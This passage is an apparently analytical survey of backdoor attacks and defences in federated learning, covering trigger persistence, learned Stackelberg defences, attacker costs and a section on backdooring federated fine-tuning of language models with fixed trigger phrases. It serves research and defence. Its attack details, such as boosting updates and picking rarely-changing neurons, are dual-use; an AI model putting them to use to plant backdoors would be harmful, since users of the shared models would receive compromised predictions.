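The table gives backdoor accuracy on marked images that the attacker did not train on. Before every measurement, the user fine-tunes the model for 50 steps on clean examples of five classes, including the target class.

| Dataset | Right after the attack | After further honest training | Same, if honest clients and users also have the marked class with correct labels |
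|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 77% | 50% | 40% |
| mini-ImageNet | 55% | 48% | 25% |
| CelebA | 90% | 67% | 60% |

The further training lasted 50 rounds on Omniglot and 100 on mini-ImageNet and CelebA. A random guess among five classes gives the target label 20% of the time. The attack on mini-ImageNet gained 35 percentage points over that level, and 28 of them remained after the further training. On Omniglot, 30 of 57 points remained, and on CelebA, 47 of 70. These figures are rough because the true starting level depends on which of the five classes the marked images resemble.

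Longer fine-tuning did little to remove the backdoor. When users took 500 steps instead of 50, backdoor accuracy on Omniglot stayed above 80% unless their examples included the marked class. On CelebA it stayed at 92%, or 85% when users had 15 examples per class instead of five. Doubling the number of clients from four to eight also made little difference.

A likely reason is that clean examples contain almost no information about the backdoor. On Omniglot, the model classifies more than 99% of the user's ordinary test images correctly, so the loss is already small and its gradient barely changes the parameters. No clean example carries the mark, so the loss does not penalise the model's response to it. The finding in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* that adaptation mostly reuses existing features is consistent with this, since a backdoor built into those features would be reused too.

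The experiment is weaker evidence about how quickly an attacker can plant a backdoor. The malicious client acts in only one round, but it trains on 50,000 small tasks for Omniglot and 150,000 for mini-ImageNet, whereas an honest client trains on 1,000 and 100 per round, respectively. It also makes up a third of the clients in that round. Chen and colleagues did not run the same attack on a conventionally trained federation, so the results cannot show whether meta-learning makes a model easier or harder to backdoor. They do show that a model can learn new classes quickly without quickly forgetting a backdoor.

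### Replacing the decision layer

The last layer of an ordinary classifier turns features into a score for each class. Chen and colleagues have each user discard this layer and keep only the part of the shared model that computes features. The user then classifies a new image by comparing its features with those of their own labelled examples, a method called a matching network. The prediction is

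ŷ = Σ a(x, xₖ) · yₖ,

where xₖ is a labelled example, yₖ is its label and the weight a(x, xₖ) is larger when the two images have more similar features. The weights add up to one. Similarity here is cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the two lists of features and ignores their length.

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose the model computes three features: fur, sails and the attacker's mark. A fox has features (1, 0, 0), a boat (0, 1, 0) and a marked boat (0, 1, 3). In the poisoned last layer, the score for "fox" is fur plus twice the mark, and the score for "boat" is sails. The marked boat scores 6 as a fox and 1 as a boat, so the backdoor works. The user's device discards that layer and compares features by cosine similarity instead. The marked boat's similarity is 0 to the user's fox and 0.32 to the user's boat, so the device labels it a boat. The backdoor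 fails because the link from the mark to "fox" was in the discarded layer, and the user's own foxes carry no mark.

But the attacker may have changed the earlier layers so that the mark activates the fur feature. The marked boat could then have features (3, 1, 0), which are much more similar to the fox's (0.95) than to the boat's (0.32). Replacing the decision layer would leave this change in place. Such a backdoor is plausible in federated meta-learning because users retrain the last layer for each new set of classes, and the backdoors in these experiments survived that retraining.

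The defence therefore also disturbs the features. Before fine-tuning, the user replaces the received parameters θ with

θ′ = δθ + (1 − δ)θᵣ,

where θᵣ is a fresh random initialisation and δ is usually 0.3, so random numbers get 70% of the weight. The user then trains a gate between 0 and 1 for each feature and a multiplier on the similarities, and finally trains these together with the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the gates help the model ignore patterns unrelated to the user's examples. In the example above they would not, because the mark feature is zero in every clean picture and its gate would receive no gradient. Real features are rarely that cleanly separated, so the gates may do more in practice.

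With δ = 0.3, backdoor accuracy fell to about 20% on Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, the level of random guessing, when the user's examples did not include the marked class. On CelebA it fell only to about 50%. Accuracy on new classes stayed above 96% on Omniglot but dropped from about 50% to 35% on mini-ImageNet, losing about half its margin over random guessing.

Further tests suggest that the random numbers matter at least as much as the missing layer. When Chen and colleagues kept the ordinary last layer but mixed in the same amount of randomness, backdoor accuracy on Omniglot fell about as far as with the full defence. On mini-ImageNet it fell to 30%, compared with 20% with the full defence. On CelebA it fell further than with matching, to between 20% and 30%, although accuracy on ordinary images was also about ten points lower. When they used matching with less randomness (δ = 0.6), the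 backdoors on Omniglot and CelebA survived. They report no test of matching without randomness. The 2020 paper's explanation, that removing the decision logic from the shared model greatly reduces the attack, therefore seems incomplete.

Neither component uses the trigger, so a user can apply the same defence after an attacker switches triggers. However, it protects only that user's copy, and the shared model keeps the backdoor. The user has to repeat the procedure, with its loss of accuracy, each time they take a new version.

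### Individual updates and group totals

The coordinate-wise median did better in the same setting, stopping the single boosted update with only a minor loss of accuracy on mini-ImageNet and CelebA. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because boosting made the malicious values much larger than the honest ones. They prefer a local defence for privacy, because it works with secure aggregation and the median does not.

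In *Meta Federated Learning* (2021), the server inspects aggregates from groups of clients rather than individual updates. If most groups' updates sum to about 12 for some parameter and one group's sum to 75, the server can discount that group without learning which member sent the large value. The "meta" in the title refers to combining updates at a level above the individual client, not to learning new tasks from few examples, so the paper is not evidence about fast adaptation by attackers or defenders.

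### A defence learned as a game

*Meta-Stackelberg* defences use meta-learning to decide how strictly a server that can see individual updates should treat them. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, then a follower sees it and picks the best reply. The leader should therefore judge each option by the reply it will provoke. Suppose that with a loose cap on update length, the server loses 5 points to an unboosted attack but 60 if the attacker boosts up to the cap, while with a strict cap it loses 30 points whatever the attacker does. An attacker who knows about the loose cap will boost, so the server should commit to the strict one.

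Pan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning*, make the server the leader and treat all the malicious clients as one follower. The server doesn't know the attacker's type, which covers its goal, its method and settings such as the number of malicious clients. One solution is a fixed strategy that does best on average over the types the server considers likely. Pan and colleagues object that the attacker's updates reveal something about its type during training, and a fixed strategy makes no use of this. They look instead for a strategy that is easy to adapt. In simplified notation, the server maximises over θ the average across attack types ξ of

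J(θ + η∇J(θ, ξ), ξ).

θ is the parameters of the defence policy, a neural network separate from the shared model, and J is the total reward the policy receives against the best response of an attacker of type ξ. The formula has the same structure as MAML's objective, with attack types as the tasks and a plus sign because the server maximises a reward.

In *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the policy sets three numbers in each round: the cap on the length of updates, the share of extreme values that a trimmed mean discards, and the strength of a defence that limits or prunes neurons in the finished model. The policy thus automates only the tuning of existing defences.

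#### Training in simulation

The first stage takes place before the real federation starts. The server needs a small sample of the clients' data, 100 images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10, and uses generative models to produce many more images from it. With these images, the server simulates a federation of ten clients, repeatedly draws a type of attack, and trains the defence policy against it. The MNIST policy trains for 100 iterations, each with ten attacks of 200 simulated rounds, which makes 200,000 rounds in total, compared with 500 in the real federation.

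Some of the simulated attackers also learn. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023), which they build on, trains an attacker by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). Pan and colleagues say that this attacker simulates the server's reactions and chooses its updates for their effect over many rounds, whereas a conventional attack aims only at the next round and ignores the server's defence. In the tests of the defence, the learned attacker changes how its clients build their updates but keeps the trigger pattern fixed, so it is adaptive in a different sense from Huang's. Henger Li and Zizhan Zheng worked on both the attack and the defence, which probably helped them simulate the attack well but also makes the evaluation less independent.

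#### Adapting during deployment

In the second stage, which starts when real federated training begins, the server keeps adjusting the policy to what it observes for the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. It cannot measure its true reward because it has neither the clients' data nor the attacker's trigger, so it estimates the reward from generated images and simulated triggers. The server can also reconstruct training images from the clients' updates and use Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger from the shared model. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but deliberately reconstructing clients' training data undermines a main reason for using federated learning.

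Both stages seem necessary. Against an untargeted attack, which only tries to ruin the model, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% with simulation alone, 37.6% when a random policy adapted during deployment, and about 69% for a version with both stages. Li and colleagues report this comparison only for an untargeted attack.

### How well the learned defence works

One version of the defence trains in simulation only against conventional attacks, which do not respond to the server. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared it with fixed defences, including combinations they tuned by hand. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by backdoor accuracy.

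| Attack | Federated averaging | Clipping and median | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 52.8% / 12.1% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Single trigger | 71.4% / 100% | 52.0% / 53.4% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Distributed trigger | 70.1% / 78.2% | 49.4% / 62.6% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Distributed trigger plus untargeted attack | 11.2% / 18.2% | 48.4% / 63.4% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

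The learned defence keeps nearly all of the model's accuracy and does especially well when two kinds of attack occur together, where a setting that suits one may be wrong for the other. But according to the experiment's description, the policy had already been exposed to each of these attacks in simulation, although an appendix gives a different list, with no distributed backdoor. The table therefore mostly tests whether the policy can recognise and handle a familiar attack.

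For the baseline that combines FLTrust with neuron clipping, the printed results under the single-trigger attack match those without an attack to four decimal places in both columns. This is more likely a copying error than a coincidence, so the comparison in that row may be wrong. Li and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, which makes the methods easier to compare but doesn't show how much the results vary.

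Another version trains against the reinforcement-learning attackers. On MNIST, it held the learned backdoor attack to 21.0%, compared with 89.9% under CRFL and 99.0% under Krum. Against the distributed attack, it did no better than CRFL, with 22.6% compared to CRFL's 21.5%.

#### When the server does not know the trigger

The tests that vary the information available to the server are the most relevant to a change of trigger. When the server had both the trigger and the target label and trained its policy on the clients' real data, it eliminated the backdoor on CIFAR-10 without much harm to the main task. Li and colleagues describe this as an upper bound that may not be practical. When the server had the trigger but not the label, results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong label. When it had the label but not the trigger, backdoor accuracy was still nearly 50% at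 the end of training.

The last result is somewhat surprising, since a cap on update length limits any trigger. A plausible explanation is that the server uses its simulated triggers to judge whether a setting works. If a weak setting stops those triggers, the policy earns a high reward even though the real trigger gets through. Replacing "triangle" with "KDD" could cause the same problem, because the server would be tuning its defence to a trigger the attacker has abandoned.

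The defense worked better when it reconstructed images and triggers during deployment, and Li and colleagues report "nearly a 70% mitigation" of the backdoor with an unknown trigger. If the attacker switched triggers, though, the server would lag behind the attack for the same reason as FLIP's clients. It would also have to resume adapting the policy, because adaptation stops after 50 or 100 rounds in these experiments.

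### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that their training method reaches an approximate equilibrium of the simulated game. To a first approximation, neither the server nor the attacker can gain more than a small amount ε by slightly changing its strategy. The number of iterations grows with 1/ε² and the number of samples per iteration with 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes 64 times as many samples in total.

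The theorem does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the attacker may still do well at an equilibrium if no small change in the defence would stop it. The proof also covers only the game the server simulates and does not show how closely that game resembles the real federation.

One of its assumptions, that the server's and attacker's rewards are strictly opposed, fits backdoors poorly. It means that whatever helps one hurts the other by a proportional amount. This is true of an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but a backdoor attacker also wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, as the server does. In the formal model, the server's reward depends only on loss on clean data, so a backdoor that leaves accuracy untouched would not lower it. The experiments use a separate reward for backdoors, but the proof still relies on strictly opposed rewards.

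The experiments also use a different algorithm from the one in the theorem, which, like full MAML, needs second derivatives. Estimating those took too much computation, so Li and colleagues used a Reptile version instead. They expect its simpler update still to point in a useful direction, but the proof doesn't establish the same convergence rate for it.

They add a bound on how much worse the policy can do against an attack it has not seen. The bound grows with the statistical distance between the sequences of models and updates that the old and new attacks produce. An attack with a new trigger may send updates that are easy to distinguish from all the earlier ones. The distance is then close to its maximum, and the bound allows almost any loss of reward. Their experiments are more encouraging, but the two unseen attacks were adaptive attacks on main-task accuracy, not backdoor attacks.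 The MNIST model reached 86.9% and 87.2% against them, compared with 86.5% against the attack used in training.

### Who gains from adapting quickly

The attacker has an easier learning problem than the server. A malicious client knows its trigger and target label, and it receives the shared model whenever it takes part, so it can test the backdoor with a few poisoned images. The server has to guess the trigger, the target label and whether a backdoor works, and a poor guess can weaken its defense. When Li and colleagues reduced the server's MNIST sample from 100 images to 20, the sample lacked two digits, and accuracy under an untargeted attack fell from 89.5% to 69.0%.

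The server has the advantage in acting on what it has learned. A new cap applies to every update in the next round, whereas the attacker has to wait until it is sampled, and its update is then averaged with others. If client 1 is sampled in one round in ten, it takes part only about ten times in a 100-round adaptation period, which may be too few for the switch to succeed without boosting. With full boosting and no effective cap, the switch could succeed long before the server has finished adapting.

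Fast adaptation therefore helps the server most in choosing how strict to be, and least in countering a particular trigger. An experiment could test this by letting the policy finish adapting, then replacing the trigger and label halfway through training. It would compare a server that keeps its adapted policy, one that starts adapting again, and one that uses a fixed cap tuned before the attack. If the fixed cap did as well as the others, the simulation would have added little protection against a switch.

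## What the attack costs and whether real federations allow it

Even a malicious client that could adapt quickly must finish its work before the round ends, and the server must select it often enough. The attacker needs computation, poisoned examples, coordination between malicious clients, and control of enough clients. In the table, "ordinary" computation means the amount an honest client does in one round.

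| Attack | Computation | Poisoned examples | Coordination | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static trigger | ordinary | one set, reused | agree on the trigger once | enough to keep reinforcing one backdoor |
| Switch learned from scratch | ordinary, but over more rounds | a new set for each switch | one message per switch | enough for one to take part soon after the switch |
| Huang's method | slightly above ordinary | a new set for each switch | none | at least one for each trigger |
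| Re-optimised trigger | for A3FL, 5 to 60 times ordinary or more | a new set whenever the pattern changes | share the pattern whenever several take part | one, in some simulations with 100 clients |

### Computation on the client

The gradient pass is a convenient unit for measuring computation. In each pass, the client runs one batch of examples forward and backward through the network to calculate how changing the network's weights would change the loss. Dao and colleagues give each client at most 500 training examples, to reflect the limited resources of real clients. With 500 examples split into eight batches of up to 64, an honest client that goes through its data twice needs 16 gradient passes.

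A static trigger takes about as much computation as honest training, since the malicious client trains in the usual way. Switching to a new trigger takes more rounds but doesn't add work to each round. Huang's method adds a test of the shared model on the client's poisoned images, which gives the weight p. If the client poisons 12% of 500 images, the test covers 60 images, less than one batch. Boosting takes a single multiplication, and the meta-learning step adds no work for the client because it is the server's ordinary averaging.

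Re-optimising a trigger is much more expensive. In A3FL's published loop, the client works through K batches and changes the pattern k times on each. Every change takes two gradient passes, one through the shared model and one through the copy that learns to ignore the trigger. The client then needs one more pass per batch to train the copy, so the total is about

K(2k + 1).

With K = k = 10, that is 210 passes, or 13 times the work of an honest client. The malicious client still has to train its local model afterwards.

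Zhang, Jia and colleagues optimise the trigger for 40 epochs but don't state K and k separately, so the amount of computation is uncertain. If they mean 40 changes to the pattern in total, the search takes between 81 and 120 passes, depending on how the client spreads the changes over batches. If each epoch instead goes through 500 images once in batches of 64, 40 epochs contain 320 batches, and even one change per batch requires 320 · 3 = 960 passes. The search therefore takes at least five times as much computation as honest training, and possibly 60 times or more.

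### Measured times

Zhang, Jia and colleagues report no running times for A3FL, but Qin and colleagues timed it against their own attack, DOPA, on a single desktop graphics card. They describe the figures as the time needed to optimise the trigger in one round:

| Dataset | DOPA | A3FL | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61 s | 179 s | 141 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 153 s | 782 s | 420 s |

Neurotoxin uses a fixed trigger and has nothing to optimise, so the times in its column must include other work, perhaps local training. If all three columns include local training, A3FL's search adds only about 38 seconds to Neurotoxin's time on CIFAR-10, and DOPA takes less than half as long as an attack with no search, which is hard to explain. If the columns measure different things, the comparison means little.

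DOPA's advantage is also questionable when measured in gradient passes. DOPA trains r copies of the shared model on b batches each and then needs r passes for every change to the pattern, so s changes take r(b + s) passes. By default it uses three copies. With b = 8, 100 changes would take 324 passes, compared with 210 for A3FL. If each pass takes the same time, DOPA would have to finish after about 16 changes to take a third of A3FL's time.

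That is possible, since DOPA makes larger changes when its copies agree, and Qin and colleagues attribute its speed to needing fewer iterations. Running the copies in parallel could also help. But DOPA's developers made these measurements themselves, so an independent timing would be useful. The claim that DOPA needs only one client is easier to accept, at least for a federation of 100, because it follows from the experimental set-up.

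### Deadlines

Servers can't wait indefinitely for slow clients, so a server may set a time limit and leave out any update that arrives later. A malicious client that is still searching for a trigger at that point misses the round. Dao and colleagues single out IBA, whose clients keep training their trigger generator until its success rate on the local model reaches a set threshold. The generator isn't guaranteed to reach that threshold in time, and they warn that this could severely delay communication.

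On a phone 20 times slower than the graphics card that Qin and colleagues used, DOPA's 61 seconds would become about 20 minutes, and A3FL's 179 seconds would become about an hour. Neither would finish within a ten-minute limit. Clients with a static trigger, or with Huang's method, would finish at about the same time as honest ones.

The limit matters most to an attacker who has to compute on the device itself, for example through malware on other people's phones, since an attacker who owns the client can use a faster computer. An attacker could also replace IBA's threshold with a fixed number of steps, which would meet a deadline more reliably but might mean sending a weaker trigger.

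By comparison, the robust aggregation rules in BackFed take the server very little time. Combining one round's updates took 0.35 seconds with plain averaging and between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds with the other rules. These rounds were small, though, and some rules scale badly. Krum compares every pair of updates, so it makes 45 comparisons for ten clients and 4,950 for 100.

### Poisoned examples

Patch triggers need little data, because the client can stamp them on images it already has. A client with 500 images would poison 60 at Huang's rate of 12%, and 125 at the 25% that Zhang, Jia and colleagues use for A3FL. To switch from the triangle to "KDD", the client must stamp and relabel the images again, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

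Triggers that occur in the world take more work to change. An attacker who wants to switch from green cars to cars with racing stripes needs photographs of striped cars, and must collect new photographs for each further switch.

Re-optimising a trigger also requires data, because the client searches for the pattern using its own images. A3FL did worse under norm clipping when the data were very unevenly distributed, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues attribute to the difference between the attacker's images and those of the federation as a whole. A client with many pictures of dogs and few of anything else would have trouble finding a pattern that makes the model assign images of every class to the target class. An attacker with a fixed trigger has a milder form of this problem, because it also has to teach the model to respond to the trigger on unfamiliar images.

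### Coordination between malicious clients

Dao and colleagues consider it unrealistic for malicious clients to share their triggers, as they do in A3FL and IBA, because sharing adds communication. A3FL's clients need to send only the 75 numbers of the patch, but IBA's have to share a whole neural network. The delay is probably a bigger problem than the added communication, because the other clients can't start training on a shared trigger until one client has found it.

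How often this matters depends on how many clients are drawn per round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and each round draws 10, two or more malicious clients take part in about 26% of rounds. With the same share of malicious clients and 50 drawn per round, that rises to about 97%.

An attacker also has to get a re-optimised trigger to whoever will use it. "KDD" can be printed on a sticker before training begins, but the final A3FL pattern does not exist until the attack ends. Static and re-optimised triggers both require control over the input that the finished model receives. Qin and colleagues list this as a limit of their own attack, since an artificial trigger is unlikely to appear in an input unless the attacker can put it there.

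Huang's clients avoid all communication, but the attacker would need very little of it. A static trigger needs one message before training, and a switch needs one message with the new trigger and label. If only client 1 knows about "KDD", the attacker waits ten rounds on average for its first chance. If all six malicious clients know, at least one takes part in 48% of rounds, and the average wait falls to about two rounds. Sharing the new trigger thus makes this wait nearly five times shorter, without any meta-learning.

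The rule against coordination makes more sense for six rival attackers with one client each, since a single attacker who controlled all six clients would have no reason to follow it.

### How many clients the attacker must control

Many experiments give the attacker a share of clients that would be hard to obtain in a large federation. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) examine poisoning attacks on production federations, which run as real services. In the abstract of their 2021 version, they criticise earlier studies for using "impractically high percentages of compromised clients" or for giving the attacker unrealistic abilities. Two of the four authors were at Google Research, so they were well placed to know the practical constraints, but their employer also has an interest in the answer.

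The federations that Dao and colleagues simulate show how quickly a percentage turns into a large number of devices or accounts:

| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | 1% of clients | 10% of clients | Average wait for one particular client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 rounds |
| FEMNIST | 3,550 | 30 | 36 | 355 | 118 rounds |
| Reddit posts | 83,293 | 100 | 833 | 8,329 | 833 rounds |
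| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 660,120 | 50 | 6,601 | 66,012 | 13,202 rounds |

Controlling 10% of a federation of 100 may be realistic, but controlling 66,012 accounts would require a very large operation. An attacker who had broken into that many phones could read their owners' messages directly and might have little interest in changing a keyboard's predictions. The cost of control depends heavily on how the operator admits clients, because fake clients would be cheaper if anyone can join.

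#### What one client can do in a large federation

DOPA's single client among 100 takes part about five times in 50 rounds. In a federation the size of the Reddit one, a single client would have a 6% chance of taking part at all in 50 rounds, and the attacker would need 83 clients to get five participations. Each update would also have a tenth of the influence, because it would be one of 100 in its round instead of one of ten. Matching DOPA's total influence without boosting would take 833 clients, which is 1% of the federation, as in the original experiment.

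This follows from a simple formula. If the attacker controls c of N clients for T rounds, and the server draws m clients per round, the expected number of malicious updates is cmT/N. Each has a weight of 1/m in the average, so their total weight is

cT/N.

An attacker can raise the total by controlling a larger share of the clients, attacking for longer or boosting. The number of clients drawn per round cancels out, so it doesn't change the total on average.

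At this scale, a single client has almost no chance of switching the model to a new backdoor. In the earlier example, with ten clients per round and no boosting, closing half the gap to the new backdoor took seven participations, or about 70 rounds. With 100 clients per round, each participation closes only a hundredth of the remaining gap, so closing half of it takes 69 participations. The client participates once every 833 rounds on average, so this would take about 57,000 rounds, or six and a half years at one round per hour. Full boosting could in principle make the switch in one participation, after an average wait of 833 rounds, or about five weeks. But the client would have to multiply its update by 100, and even a generous limit on update length would prevent that.

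The attacker's time may also be limited. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to be durable because a production model keeps receiving updates and no attacker can realistically keep attacking throughout. If the attacker loses access to its clients after a few hundred rounds, switching triggers takes time that the attacker could have used to reinforce the original backdoor.

#### Federations of organisations

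An attacker faces fewer obstacles in a small federation of hospitals or banks. If ten hospitals train a model together and all take part in every round, an attacker who controls one hospital's computers controls 10% of the clients. The attacker never has to wait for the server to select that hospital, so it can start teaching the model a new trigger in the next round. Hospital computers are also faster than phones, so a computationally heavy trigger search is less of an obstacle.

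Huang's scenario therefore fits such a federation much better than one of phones. The attacker faces other risks there, since the participants know one another and a suspicious update is easier to trace to an institution. Results from simulations also may not transfer. Dao and colleagues point out that data may differ far more between organisations than between the clients in their benchmark, which includes no medical data.

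#### Backdoors and untargeted attacks

*Back to the Drawing Board* focuses on untargeted poisoning, not backdoors. The objection to unrealistic shares of malicious clients applies to backdoor experiments too, but evidence that a federation resists untargeted poisoning would not show that it resists backdoors. Honest clients train directly against anything that harms the main task but disturb a backdoor only by accident, so a group of malicious clients too small to ruin a model might still plant a backdoor in it.

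*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* assumes that the attacker knows neither the task nor its labels, because the company that runs the training has no obligation to reveal them. It concludes that none of the existing attacks it reviewed is feasible under that condition. This objection doesn't apply to Huang's setting, where every client labels its own examples and must know the task. The assumptions to check there are the share of clients that are malicious and how often they participate.

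### Tests on federated-learning platforms

Most attack experiments run in simulations that the researchers wrote themselves. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) also tried their attack on TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL, four platforms that organisations can use to build a federation. They report that all four were vulnerable. To their knowledge, few or no earlier backdoor attacks had been tested this way.

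The attacker controls one client and picks a few neurons that change little during training but respond strongly to the trigger. It trains the backdoor into those neurons only, so that honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. When the attacker used 10% of the neurons, the attack's success rate exceeded 90% on both eye disease detection and face recognition.

On a task of predicting loan repayment, an earlier attack that boosts the whole update reduced main-task accuracy by about 21.3%, while the new attack reduced it by 4.3%. Shi and colleagues explain that boosting makes the shared model resemble one trained on a single client's data, which may work poorly for other clients. The drop in accuracy is also a weakness of Huang's method, because an operator who checks accuracy after each round could notice it without seeing individual updates.

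To find neurons that rarely change, the client has to compare the shared model across several rounds. This is easy for a hospital that takes part in every round, but a phone that the server selects once in 833 rounds would collect the versions it needs slowly, unless the attacker could get them some other way.

The tests suggest that the platforms' software does not by itself stop a manipulated update, even from a single client. They can't show whether a particular company's service is vulnerable, because that also depends on how hard it is to enter the company's federation, how often its server would select the attacker's client, and what checks the company runs before it releases a model. An operator can make these conditions stricter without changing the platform.

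### Fine-tuning language models

Federations can also fine-tune an existing language model on text that clients keep private. Dao and colleagues provide the closest evidence here. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact language model, to judge whether tweets are positive or negative. After 2,000 rounds without an attack, 10% of the clients attacked for 200 rounds, poisoning all their examples with a fixed trigger sentence and boosting their updates. The attack success rate was consistently above 95% and stayed there for 200 rounds after the attack ended.

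The attack was noticeable at first because main-task accuracy fell from 72.7% by more than three percentage points before gradually recovering. It also relied on 66,012 malicious accounts, so it provides little evidence about what one client, or a few dozen, could do to a language model in a federation of that size.

Re-optimised triggers would be harder to use on large language models. A3FL keeps a second copy of the model, which is no problem for a small image classifier, but for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the extra copy takes 14 gigabytes, and DOPA's three copies take 42. The copies would be much smaller if clients trained only a few added parameters and left the rest fixed. Text is also harder to optimise than pixels because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness. Fixed phrases may therefore remain the more practical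 choice, and switching from one phrase to another would be closer to Huang's setting than most of the image attacks are.

### The absence of documented incidents

There appears to be no public record of a real attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed federation. Shi and colleagues controlled both the attacker and the honest clients in their tests.

This absence is weak evidence that no attack has happened. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server, by design, cannot see how clients produce their updates. A good backdoor also leaves main-task accuracy unchanged, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to test for it. An operator who did find a backdoor might not announce it.

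Suppose a successful attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. The probability that ten successful attacks all stay secret is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, that probability would be about 0.1%. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent attacks with obvious effects, such as untargeted poisoning that ruins a widely used model, but it can't rule out a few unnoticed backdoors.

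It also does not show that defences work. Attackers may have stayed away because controlling enough clients costs too much, or because easier crimes pay better. In that case, a new federation with fewer participants or looser admission rules could be at much greater risk than existing ones, even with the same defences.

Operators could get better evidence by searching their released models for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, for example, works even with secure aggregation. If a search of many deployed image models found nothing, it would mean that small patch backdoors are probably rare. The search could still miss triggers that a generator makes for each input, and natural triggers such as green cars.
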